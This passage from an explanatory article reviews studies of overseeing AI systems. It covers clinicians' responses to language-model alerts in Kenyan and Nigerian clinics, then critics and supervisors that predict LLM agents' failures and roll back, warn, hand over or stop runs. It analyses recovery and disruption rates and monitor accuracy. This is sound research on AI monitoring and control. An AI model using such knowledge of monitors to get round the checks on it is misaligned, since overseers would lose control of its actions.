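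But the notes may also have improved more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, gave malaria drugs without a positive test, or diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but the one on blood pressure included thousands of adults, and officers with the tool made slightly fewer new diagnoses (4.7% of patients, compared with 5.5%). Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

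### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. The officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

The counts that Agweyu and colleagues give for each step show which advice the officers followed.

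| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe and appropriate** | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| **Neutral** | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| **Unsafe or inappropriate** | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

A person who makes the final decision should improve the outcome by rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice. The officers did this to some extent, since they rejected 40% of the unsafe recommendations (17) and 22% of the safe ones (206). But they were as likely to follow unsafe advice fully as safe advice. If the panel was right, the rejections did more good than harm only if following an unsafe recommendation is, on average, more than 12 times as bad as ignoring a safe one.

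Officers had followed part of the advice in 487 of the 716 responses that the panel considered unjustified, so the 71.6% figure does not mean that they ignored most alerts. Some of these officers may have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a medicine being out of stock or a patient refusing a test.

The panel judged whether the advice was safe and appropriate. It did not judge whether the patient would have come to harm without it, so the 91.8% figure does not show that nearly all the alerts were needed. Vyonne Njeri, the officer who treated the boy with the heart defect, told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

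In the safety review of the earlier, on-request version, reviewers found harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits, and clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 of them (58%). When the clinician's original plan carried a risk, the tool's advice led them to reduce it only 22% of the time. These figures seem to show even worse judgment, but when Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the most serious cases of harmful advice, they found that the model had mostly endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. In those cases, the model had missed an error rather than caused one, and the clinician may have "followed" the advice only by sticking to the original plan.

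### A Nigerian study with physicians who saw the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, reports a study in Kano, Nigeria, that did not rely only on notes. At two clinics, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, and later graded both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia.

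The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

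The laboratory results were also mixed. The feedback led workers to drop about 30 malaria tests, nearly all of which would have been negative. It also led them to add 27 tests for anemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, but only one test of each kind found the condition.

Three academic physicians then reviewed the written records of 59 of these patients, with two of them rating each case. They found that errors fell by 16 percentage points, while the physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers chose these patients because the first ratings showed serious harm or a large change, so the gap may not be typical. Much of the gap seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the model's advice more highly. The academics may have better understood the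 long-term risk, or the treating physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to keep taking the medicine.

Either way, people who read the notes can see a benefit that people who met the patients do not. This weakens both the evidence from Penda's better-rated notes and the panel's view that most officers responded wrongly to red alerts.

The Nigerian results do not show that health workers are good at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice, though. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to label each recommendation by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have, and 35% would have moved it further away. The workers followed 37% of the helpful recommendations and 34% of the unhelpful ones. They were more selective about prescriptions (52% and 35%) than about laboratory tests (48% and 45%). The workers knew their plans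 would not affect anyone's treatment, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also received feedback on every patient, with no colors to separate serious problems from minor suggestions.

In both countries, the tool left the decision to the person whose plan it had questioned. That person has already judged the plan reasonable and may lack the knowledge to recognize the mistake. A supervising physician would be a more independent reviewer, and the review of Penda's earlier version suggests testing a tool that shows its advice only to supervisors. But a supervisor working from the notes would not know everything the clinician learned by seeing the patient. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its advice about laboratory tests improved. Even then, it made more than one recommendation per patient that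 would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

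## Correcting an AI agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent, unlike a patient, can go through the same case twice, with and without an overseer, so researchers can count the failures that the interventions fixed and the successes they ruined. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did this with three agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. Their overseer scored very well at predicting failure, but it often made the agents perform worse.

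### The critic

The overseer is a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's work so far and estimates the probability that the task will fail. Vasudev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from earlier runs. They labeled each step by whether its run eventually succeeded, so a sensible step counted as a sign of failure if the run later failed.

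On new tasks, the critic's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94. This is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failing case than to a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The critic was less well calibrated. Its probabilities differed from the observed failure rates by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, even after Vasudev and colleagues adjusted them.

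The critic intervened when its estimated probability of failure exceeded 0.6. Under the basic formula, that threshold is appropriate if a needless interruption is 1.5 times as bad as a missed failure. The researchers tried two interventions. A rollback undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again. A warning leaves the action in place and is a message that the agent may be heading for failure and should reconsider. They tested each intervention with the critic's original probabilities and with the adjusted ones, for four versions in total. Each task allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions.

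The agents ran on the language models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They attempted 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. They also attempted 30 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that can involve web browsing and other tools, and 202 household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

### Counting recoveries and disruptions

Suppose an agent working alone fails a share *p* of its tasks. With the critic switched on, a share *r* of those failures become successes (the recovery rate), and a share *d* of the successes become failures (the disruption rate). The success rate therefore changes by

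*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *pr* + *pd* > *d*, or

***p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)**

The result has the same form as *C*/(*C* + *L*), with *d* replacing *C* and *r* replacing *L*. But *p* is now the base rate of failure across all tasks, so the formula shows whether to use the critic at all for a given agent and kind of work.

Vasudev and colleagues first ran a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. Qwen failed 89% of the tasks on its own, above the threshold. The predicted gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

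The pilot's actual gain was 4.7 points, and the difference is only rounding. The agreement is no evidence for the formula, because *r* and *d* came from the same runs. The published percentages fit 150 runs, three for each task, with these outcomes:

| | Failed with the critic | Succeeded with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed alone (134)** | 118 | 16 |
| **Succeeded alone (16)** | 9 | 7 |

These counts show a mistake in the paper's advice. When *d* is greater than *r*, the paper recommends running the task several times and choosing the best attempt instead of intervening. In the pilot, *d* was almost five times *r*, yet the critic helped. Failures were so much more common than successes that 12% of the failures (16 runs) outnumbered 56% of the successes (9 runs). A *d* greater than *r* means only that the threshold is above 50%. The paper also describes the ALFWorld gains as cases where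 *d*/*r* is below 1, which is true of the counts but not of the rates.

### Results on the three benchmarks

| | Success alone | With the best version of the critic | With the worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotPotQA: Qwen** | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| **HotPotQA: GLM** | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| **HotPotQA: MiniMax** | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| **GAIA: Qwen** | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| **GAIA: GLM** | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
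| **GAIA: MiniMax** | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| **ALFWorld: Qwen** | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| **ALFWorld: GLM** | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| **ALFWorld: MiniMax** | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version of the critic improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the least harmful version, and 30 on GAIA. Those losses are far too large to be due to chance. The GAIA losses for Qwen and GLM are less certain, because the experiment used 30 tasks, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 12 points.

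The best result was Qwen's gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld, from warnings based on the original probabilities. The evidence for it is weak. Its one-sided *P* was 0.014, but Vasudev and colleagues tested four versions, and their planned correction for this requires the best result to have a *P* of 0.0125 or lower. They call the gain directional evidence.

The paper's combined recovery and disruption counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are hard to reconcile with these results. For Qwen, they show 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, a net gain, yet Qwen did worse on both benchmarks. The corresponding rates (17% and 22%) give a threshold of 56%. Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks, so by these rates it should have gained about 10 points there, but it lost between 4 and 10. The success rates in the table are safer to rely on because calculating them doesn't require matching individual runs.

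### Interrupting an agent that already has the answer

On HotPotQA, whenever the critic turned a success into a failure, the agent alone had answered correctly within its first two steps. In one case, Qwen immediately gave the correct year that a radio show started, 1974. After three interventions and a long search, it changed its answer to 2004.

An intervention could also lead to more. The agent abandoned its answer and started searching, the critic flagged the search, and the agent ran out of actions before answering. The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

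GLM was much less sensitive to interventions than MiniMax. Vasudev and colleagues partly attribute this to the adjusted probabilities, which reduced interventions by 71% for GLM but only 3% for MiniMax. However, with the original probabilities, the critic interrupted both agents about equally often (2.5 and 2.8 times per task), and rollbacks still lowered MiniMax's score on HotPotQA by 26 points without lowering GLM's. False interventions can therefore seriously harm one agent while barely affecting another.

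The paper suggests forbidding interventions in the first two steps. With Qwen on HotPotQA, a stricter rule that allowed interventions only after step 5 did slightly better than the standard critic (53% compared with 51%), but still worse than no critic. On ALFWorld, where tasks take longer, the same rule eliminated the gain. *AEGIS* (2026), a robotics paper, cites these findings as the reason for its safeguard against harmful early interventions.

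### How accurate the critic was in use

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that how an agent reacts to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. But the critic seems to have been much less accurate in use than an AUROC of 0.94 suggests. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, it intervened at least three times on 78 of them. Qwen alone had answered 58 correctly, so the critic must have interrupted it repeatedly on at least 36 of those 58. When the researchers replaced the critic with random interruptions at the same rate, Qwen's success rate was 49%, barely below the 51% with the real critic.

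A critic can get a high AUROC by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, has an AUROC of 0.90 without reading any of the attempts. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.5. The paper reports that several existing monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on this same-task comparison early in a run. In replays of recorded runs, stopping early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

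*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found the same problem with newer coding agents. A score based only on how many other models had failed a task reached 0.92, while predictors that read the agent's work reached about 0.62. Knowing that a task is hard helps decide whether to attempt it, but a retry is least likely to succeed on a task beyond the agent's ability.

Neither study tested Vasudev and colleagues' critic. But its training and test data mixed HotPotQA questions with the harder GAIA tasks, so it could have scored well partly by telling the two apart.

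The researchers also calculated what a perfect critic could achieve on HotPotQA by rolling back actions only in runs that would otherwise fail.

| | Alone | Actual critic (rollback, adjusted probabilities) | Perfect critic | Perfect choice between two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen** | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| **GLM** | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| **MiniMax** | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

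Vasudev and colleagues emphasize that even perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 points, because most failures are hard to correct. But it would also prevent all the damage, which for MiniMax is the difference between gaining 4 points and losing 26. They measure *d* over every task the agent would have completed, including those where the critic didn't intervene, so a critic with fewer false alarms has a lower *d*. Accuracy in recognizing which runs are failing therefore matters a great deal.

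The researchers also tried a critic with 14 billion parameters, but its AUROC reached 0.93 at best, probably because its training data was no more varied. They never used it to intervene, so it remains unclear whether a better critic would help. Changing the threshold at which the small critic intervened did not prevent losses. Qwen lost 3 points at 0.7, the best setting, 14 at 0.5, and 9 at 0.9. This uneven pattern suggests that differences of several points are partly noise.

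### Choosing among finished attempts

When interventions are disruptive, the paper's preferred alternative is to let the agent finish two attempts and keep the better one (last column of the table). Always choosing the better attempt would add 7 to 11 points, more than perfect intervention would. More attempts raise this maximum gain further. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that one coding agent solved 34% of tasks on a single attempt and 53% at least once in five attempts.

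The difficulty is knowing which attempt is right. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic's scores to choose between a successful and a failed attempt, the scores picked the successful one on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to expect near-perfect choices. Running a task twice also costs about twice as much, and it suits only work that an agent can safely repeat, such as drafting an answer to a question, but not placing an order.

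### A short step limit and older agents

The critic helped only where agents failed most of the time, and on ALFWorld the 15-action limit probably caused many of the failures. Qwen-3-8B completed 5.8% of the chores under that limit. In *Parametric Skills* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), the same model completed about 76% when it was allowed 50 steps and given written instructions. Even a specially trained agent that completed 97.8% of the chores took 14.7 steps on average when it succeeded (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, 2026).

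Three newer models in *GraphACM* (2026) completed 54% to 81% of their ALFWorld tasks, in runs averaging 22 to 33 steps. Their failure rates of 19% to 46% are far below the pilot's threshold of 82%. If the pilot's recovery and disruption rates applied to these models, the critic would lower their completion rates by at least 25 percentage points.

Newer agents may also need less help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents fixed 725 of them unaided, typically within two or three steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46% of its errors on desktop tasks, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66%. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of coding agents' successful runs contained at least one error. A critic that reacts to every error would therefore interrupt many runs that were going to succeed.

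### More specific corrections

The warning in these experiments did not identify the error. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) argues that feedback helps only if it shows the agent the error, the agent acts on the feedback, the fix works, and the repaired run ends correctly. A general warning often fails to show the agent the error.

Adding detail to a warning does not always help, though. When Vasudev and colleagues had the agent's own model write an explanation of each warning, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 50% to 54%, still below the 57% it achieved alone, while MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%.

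In *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), corrections aimed at particular mistakes raised success rates more than written feedback did. The system intervenes when a computer-using agent repeats itself or declares a task finished. It selects an action that breaks the repetition, and it lets the agent finish only if several parallel predictions all agree that the task is done. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, instead train the overseer to predict how much an intervention would help.

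*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest live test, which was run at Meta. When a second model detected a problem in a coding agent's run, such as the agent ignoring the tool the user had asked for, the researchers added specific instructions to the run. The paper reports that agents recovered in 91% of runs with a single intervention. However, it counted an agent as recovered if the misbehavior stopped and the agent made progress over the next 15 steps, which some agents would have done without help.

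Their controlled comparisons show smaller benefits. The detector found misbehavior in 15.1% of checks when the system corrected agents and 18.6% when it only watched. In a 15-day experiment that split live traffic in half, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often with the system on, and agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. These modest gains came from real work, and none of the reported measures got worse. Nanda and colleagues did not report how many tasks succeeded, so the recovery and disruption rates remain unknown.

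### Running a 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot before anyone turns on a critic:

1. Choose 50 to 100 tasks of the kind the agent will actually do.
2. Run the agent on each task with and without the critic, from the same starting point.
3. Count the four outcomes and calculate *p*, *r* and *d*.
4. Use the critic only if *p* exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*) by a safety margin.

On the pilot data, the last step amounts to checking whether recoveries outnumber disruptions. The formula is more useful than that check only when the failure rate is expected to change while *r* and *d* stay the same. The ALFWorld results cast doubt on whether *r* and *d* do stay the same. Qwen succeeded alone in 10.7% of the pilot runs but only 5.8% of the runs in the full experiment. With the new failure rate, the pilot's values of *r* and *d* predict a gain of about 8 points, but rollbacks produced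 a gain of 1 to 2 points.

The estimates are also very uncertain. The disruption rate of 56% comes from 16 successful runs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 77%. The interval for the recovery rate is about 7% to 19%. Combining the extremes puts the threshold between 64% and 91%, which includes Qwen's failure rate of 89%. The interval for the gain runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 11.

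Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat three runs of the same task as independent. Vasudev and colleagues calculated their own intervals by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the results). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that bootstrapping performs poorly on small evaluations and recommended alternatives such as Bayesian intervals.

Some apparent recoveries and disruptions are also luck. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the share solved varied by 2 to 6 points between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success on every task. If it tries again with no critic, it will "recover" 10% of its failures and "disrupt" 90% of its successes. The threshold is then 90%, the same as its failure rate, and the formula correctly predicts no change. But anyone looking at the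 two rates separately would conclude that the retry had done great damage. Running the agent a second time without the critic shows how much of each rate is luck.

A 50-task pilot can still detect a large loss. A loss like MiniMax's on HotPotQA would be about 13 of the 50 tasks, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Detecting small gains takes far more data. The full ALFWorld experiment, with 202 tasks run three times each, could reliably detect a change of about 4 points, so confirming a gain of 2.8 points would take roughly 400 tasks.

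## Choosing between letting an agent continue, replacing it and stopping it

Recovery and disruption rates show whether a critic is worth turning on for a whole class of tasks. Once it is on, the critic still has to choose an action at each point in a run, and knowing that the run is likely to fail is not enough to make that choice. A stronger model might be able to rescue the run, or the agent might have made a mistake that nobody can repair, in which case stopping at least avoids more wasted work.

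Zhang and colleagues write *Q*(action) for the expected outcome of taking an action at a given point in a run, after subtracting its costs. The intervention value is then

***Q*(intervene) − *Q*(continue)**

A failure predictor estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it continues. That helps with the second term but not the first.

### Two runs with the same risk

Suppose two runs each have an 82% chance of failing if the agent continues. A success scores +1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing the run to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. Zhang and colleagues use these values for household chores, along with a small penalty per step that this example ignores. The stronger model's chances of success below are invented.

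| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk of failure if the agent continues** | 82% | 82% |
| **Chance that the stronger model succeeds** | 90% | 10% |
| ***Q*(continue)** | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| ***Q*(hand over)** | 0.75 | −0.85 |
| **Intervention value** | 1.39 | −0.21 |
| **Best action** | Hand over | Quit |

An overseer that knows only the risk has to treat both runs alike. It averages −0.05 per run if it hands both over and 0 if it quits both. An overseer that chooses correctly for each run averages 0.375.

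When the overseer can also stop the agent, it has to compare the expected outcomes of all three actions, because the intervention value only compares handing over with continuing. If the stronger model had a 30% chance of success in Run B, handing over would beat continuing by 0.19 but would still be worse than stopping.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give a similar example for restarting an agent from scratch. Half of the runs would succeed if left alone, and an alarm flags 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. If a restart succeeds with probability *s*, acting on every alarm changes the success rate by

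0.45*s* − 0.05(1 − *s*) = 0.5*s* − 0.05

The alarm is 90% accurate regardless of *s*, the probability that a restart works. But acting on it lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if restarts never work, has no effect if they work 10% of the time, and raises the success rate by 35 points if they work 80% of the time.

### Why recalibration cannot separate the runs

Suppose only 70% of runs with a score of 82% fail. Recalibration then changes the scores of Run A and Run B to 70%, which is more accurate but still the same for both.

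The same is true of thresholds in general. A strictly increasing adjustment to the risk score keeps all runs in the same order, so any group of runs that a threshold on the new score selects could already be selected by a threshold on the old one.

Calibration still matters when an overseer calculates its threshold from costs. Zhang and colleagues instead chose thresholds by testing them on past runs, which compensates for a score that is consistently too high or too low.

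### Replaying a run to one point

Ordinary logs show only what followed the action the overseer took. Zhang and colleagues got the missing outcomes by replaying runs in simulated environments:

1. They let an agent attempt a task and recorded every step.
2. They chose a point in the run and repeated the recorded steps up to it, discarding any replay that differed from the original.
3. From that point, they let the agent continue and recorded the outcome, then went back and handed the run over instead. Quitting always scored zero.
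4. They trained a controller to predict these outcomes from information available at that point, such as the number of steps so far, the type of action the agent proposed and its stated confidence.

The trained controller chooses one action and never tries out the alternatives.

The main experiments used ALFWorld, the household simulation also used in the critic experiments, with two small language models as the agents. When the overseer intervened, the simulation's built-in planner took over until it finished the chore or reached the 20-step limit.

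Each action ran only once from each point, so some outcomes were due to luck. When the researchers ran both alternatives five more times from 72 of the ALFWorld points, the best action changed at only three.

They measured controllers by regret, which is the outcome of the best action at a point minus the outcome of the action the controller chose, averaged over all points. A controller that always chooses the best action has zero regret. Quitting a run that the planner would have completed gives a regret of slightly under 0.95 at that point, because a success is worth 1, minus 0.05 for the handover and a small penalty for steps.

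### Changing only the training label

In the central experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the 26 input features and the learning method the same and changed only what the model learned to predict. The first five versions also used the same rule for turning a prediction into an action, but the last needed a different one because it made two predictions.

| What the model learned to predict | Regret |
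|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
| The outcome if the agent continued | 0.451 |
| The difference between the two outcomes | 0.152 |
| Whether the planner would succeed | 0.124 |
| The outcome if the planner took over | 0.094 |
| Both outcomes, predicted separately | 0.069 |

Predicting the planner's outcome instead of the agent's failure cut regret by 0.419 (0.340 to 0.501). Predicting the intervention value directly did slightly worse, probably because a single difference between two options cannot show when both are bad and stopping is best.

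On a second set of points, mostly from the middle of runs, the same switch cut regret from 0.295 to 0.098. Always handing over, whatever had happened in the run, did better on these points than the model trained to predict failure, with a regret of 0.263.

When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% of cases, quitting in 48%, and letting the agent continue in about 6%. A high score usually meant the run was in trouble, but it gave little indication of whether to intervene or quit.

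Recalibration did not help in practice either. A standard method reduced the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

### Handing over to a real model

The planner is an unusually capable replacement, so Zhang and colleagues also tested their controller on 300 new ALFWorld tasks with GPT-5.4, a much larger language model, as the replacement. After each of the agent's steps, the controller could let the agent continue, hand the rest of the task to GPT-5.4, or stop.

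| | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Handed over | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always continue** | 24% | 76% | 0% | 0% | −0.72 |
| **Always hand over** | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | −0.39 |
| **Act on predicted failure** | 37% | 36% | 27% | 48% | −0.15 |
| **Controller trained on all outcomes** | 45% | 27% | 28% | 35% | 0.02 |

The controller handed over less often than the failure-based overseer and succeeded more often. It also succeeded more often than a policy of always handing over, probably because the original agent finished some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed.

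The 8-point gain in success amounts to 23 tasks. Both policies faced the same 300 tasks, which should make the comparison more precise than if they had faced separate sets. With separate sets, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so chance could nearly explain the gain. The controller's average score was also higher in all six groups of 50 tasks.

Quitting every task after one step would have scored −0.01, so by this scoring the agents were barely worth running even with the best controller. That conclusion depends on the penalty for a failure being as large as the reward for a success. If failures scored zero and the policies behaved the same way, the controller would score 0.29, and acting on predicted failure and always handing over would each score 0.21.

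Zhang and colleagues also did not test a controller that learned only when to quit, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from better stopping.

### Where the gains were small

The benefit varied widely between benchmarks. Compared with acting on predicted failure, the full controller reduced regret by 0.396 on ALFWorld and 0.076 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. The reduction was much smaller on two reasoning benchmarks. It was 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 0.019 on the multi-document questions of HotpotQA, where the interval included zero (−0.020 to 0.061).

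On the reasoning benchmarks, the intervention was to have the same model check and redo its answer. If that rarely fixes anything, choosing better when to do it cannot help much. To test whether this limited the gains, the researchers recalculated the results as if every check produced the right answer. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weak intervention had limited it. On HotpotQA, the gain rose only from 0.043 to 0.052.

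A partial intervention also changed which label worked best. When the ALFWorld planner took only two or three steps before the episode ended, predicting only the planner's outcome gave higher regret than predicting failure. Predicting both outcomes was the only option that still helped.

Collecting the training data took about twice as long as recording continuations alone, although in a separate experiment, using only a quarter of the extra branches preserved 92% of the gain. The larger obstacle is that the method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A company can reset a test copy of its software but can't undo an email that a customer has already read.

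Ordinary records of agents' runs are a poor basis for deciding whether to let an agent continue or restart it. Jain and Vedam examined 130 runs by coding agents, five for each combination of task and model, and compared continuing with restarting at several points. None of their 103 comparisons was conclusive under a strict statistical test. A less strict test might have settled some, but five runs per combination are very few.

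### The same alarm with different responses

The response to an alarm also mattered in a test with coding agents. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, stopped runs that a monitor predicted would fail and restarted them with the same model. Without restarts, the agent solved 66.6% of tasks. With the same alarms, restarting from scratch raised this to only 66.8%, while restarting with the old edits available, for the agent to use or ignore, raised it to 71.8%.

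Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, replayed runs by simulated robot arms. Of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a point from which continuing would have given at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, may release the object, and pulls back before trying again, raised the number to 34. But in two sets of runs with a deliberately weakened robot, recovery gave fewer failed runs such a chance than continuing did.

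The study also shows that fewer false alarms are tolerable when intervening is expensive. It assumed that resetting the robot costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt. Stopping a doomed attempt immediately then saves about a fifth of the cost of a reset, but stopping a good attempt costs more than a full reset. With 11% to 14% of attempts failing, even a detector that caught every failure immediately would lose more than it saved if it stopped more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the good attempts.

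Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, in the two main sets of runs, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening.

### One replacement action before an irreversible step

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave overseers a much smaller power than replacing the whole agent. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where small language models handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A program checked whether the final refunds, cancellations, stock levels and emails were right.

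Five models acted as live supervisors on 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded. Before each irreversible action, such as issuing a refund or declaring the task finished, the supervisor was shown the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run, could not send the agent instructions and was not told how the run had ended.

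To measure the effect of a replacement, Canale and Soulis had the same agent continue alone five times from the replacement action and five times from its original action. The runs from the original action showed how often the agent would have succeeded anyway. If four of five attempts succeeded after the replacement and one of five after the original, the effect was +60 percentage points. They then deducted 5 points for each intervention.

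| Supervisor | Net score over all 87 runs | Effect on the 62 failing runs, before the charge | Failing runs with an intervention | False interventions on the 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | +29.1 | +45.5 | 59 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | +27.5 | +43.5 | 62 | 3 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | +21.7 | +35.5 | 61 | 1 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | +19.7 | +32.9 | 62 | 8 |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | +18.1 | +30.6 | 62 | 3 |

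Every supervisor intervened on nearly all the failing runs, so the differences in score came mainly from how well the replacements worked. The order of the supervisors stayed the same whether the penalty for each intervention was 0 or 20 points. The net scores have margins of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the top two supervisors are too close to tell apart.

The supervisors might have told successful runs from failing ones by recognizing the agent, since 18 of the 25 successful runs came from the strongest agent and none of the failing runs did. If they had distrusted the weaker agents, they would have interrupted those agents' successes more often than the strongest agent's. But with six more successes from the weaker agents included, supervisors interrupted 8% of the weaker agents' successes and 18% of the strongest agent's.

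The net scores are high partly because 71% of the runs were failing. If only 10% were failing and the effects stayed the same, Gemini's net score would be about +4.4 and Luna's about +2.1.

The agents also worked without extended reasoning, while the supervisors reasoned before each decision. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failing runs and was also the second-best supervisor. Letting the agent reason longer might therefore have prevented some of the same failures.

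### Diagnosing afterward and preventing live

Canale and Soulis also asked 13 models to diagnose the 62 failures afterward. Each model saw the whole run, knew the run had failed, and could replace any one action. Four of these models also served as live supervisors, and the table gives their effects on the failing runs, excluding the 5-point penalty.

| | Diagnosing afterward | Supervising live | Difference |
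|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Sol was among the better models at diagnosis, although the study could not reliably distinguish between any two of the 13 models. Of the four drops, only Sol's was too large to attribute to chance (−23 to −5).

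A live supervisor could act only before irreversible steps, but this restriction probably does not explain the drop. In 90% of its diagnoses, Sol chose a step where a live supervisor could also have acted, and those diagnoses had an average effect of +48.2.

In 81% of its live interventions, Sol made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy document, instead of correcting the agent's next action. The other supervisors did this in 41% to 48% of theirs. Sol also intervened earliest on average, and in 40% of runs it intervened before the step it later identified as the one to change.

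An early reminder to read a document leaves the decision to the agent, which can make the same mistake later, when the supervisor has already used its only intervention. A supervisor that could act twice might do much better with the same approach, but Canale and Soulis did not test this, or whether Sol would wait longer with different instructions.

One clear drop among four models is a good reason to test a supervisor on live runs before relying on it, but it doesn't show that good diagnosticians generally make poor supervisors.

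### Why false interventions did so little damage

The five supervisors made 17 false interventions on the 25 successful runs. Each supervisor's average effect across those runs was between 0.0 and +0.8 points. In the critic experiments, by contrast, one agent lost 26 points on one benchmark and 30 on another.

One likely reason is that the critic's rollbacks and warnings could lead the agent to abandon a right answer without giving it a better action to take. The supervisors in the retail simulation instead replaced the agent's action with a specific one, usually a refund or an email, and the agent still completed the task.

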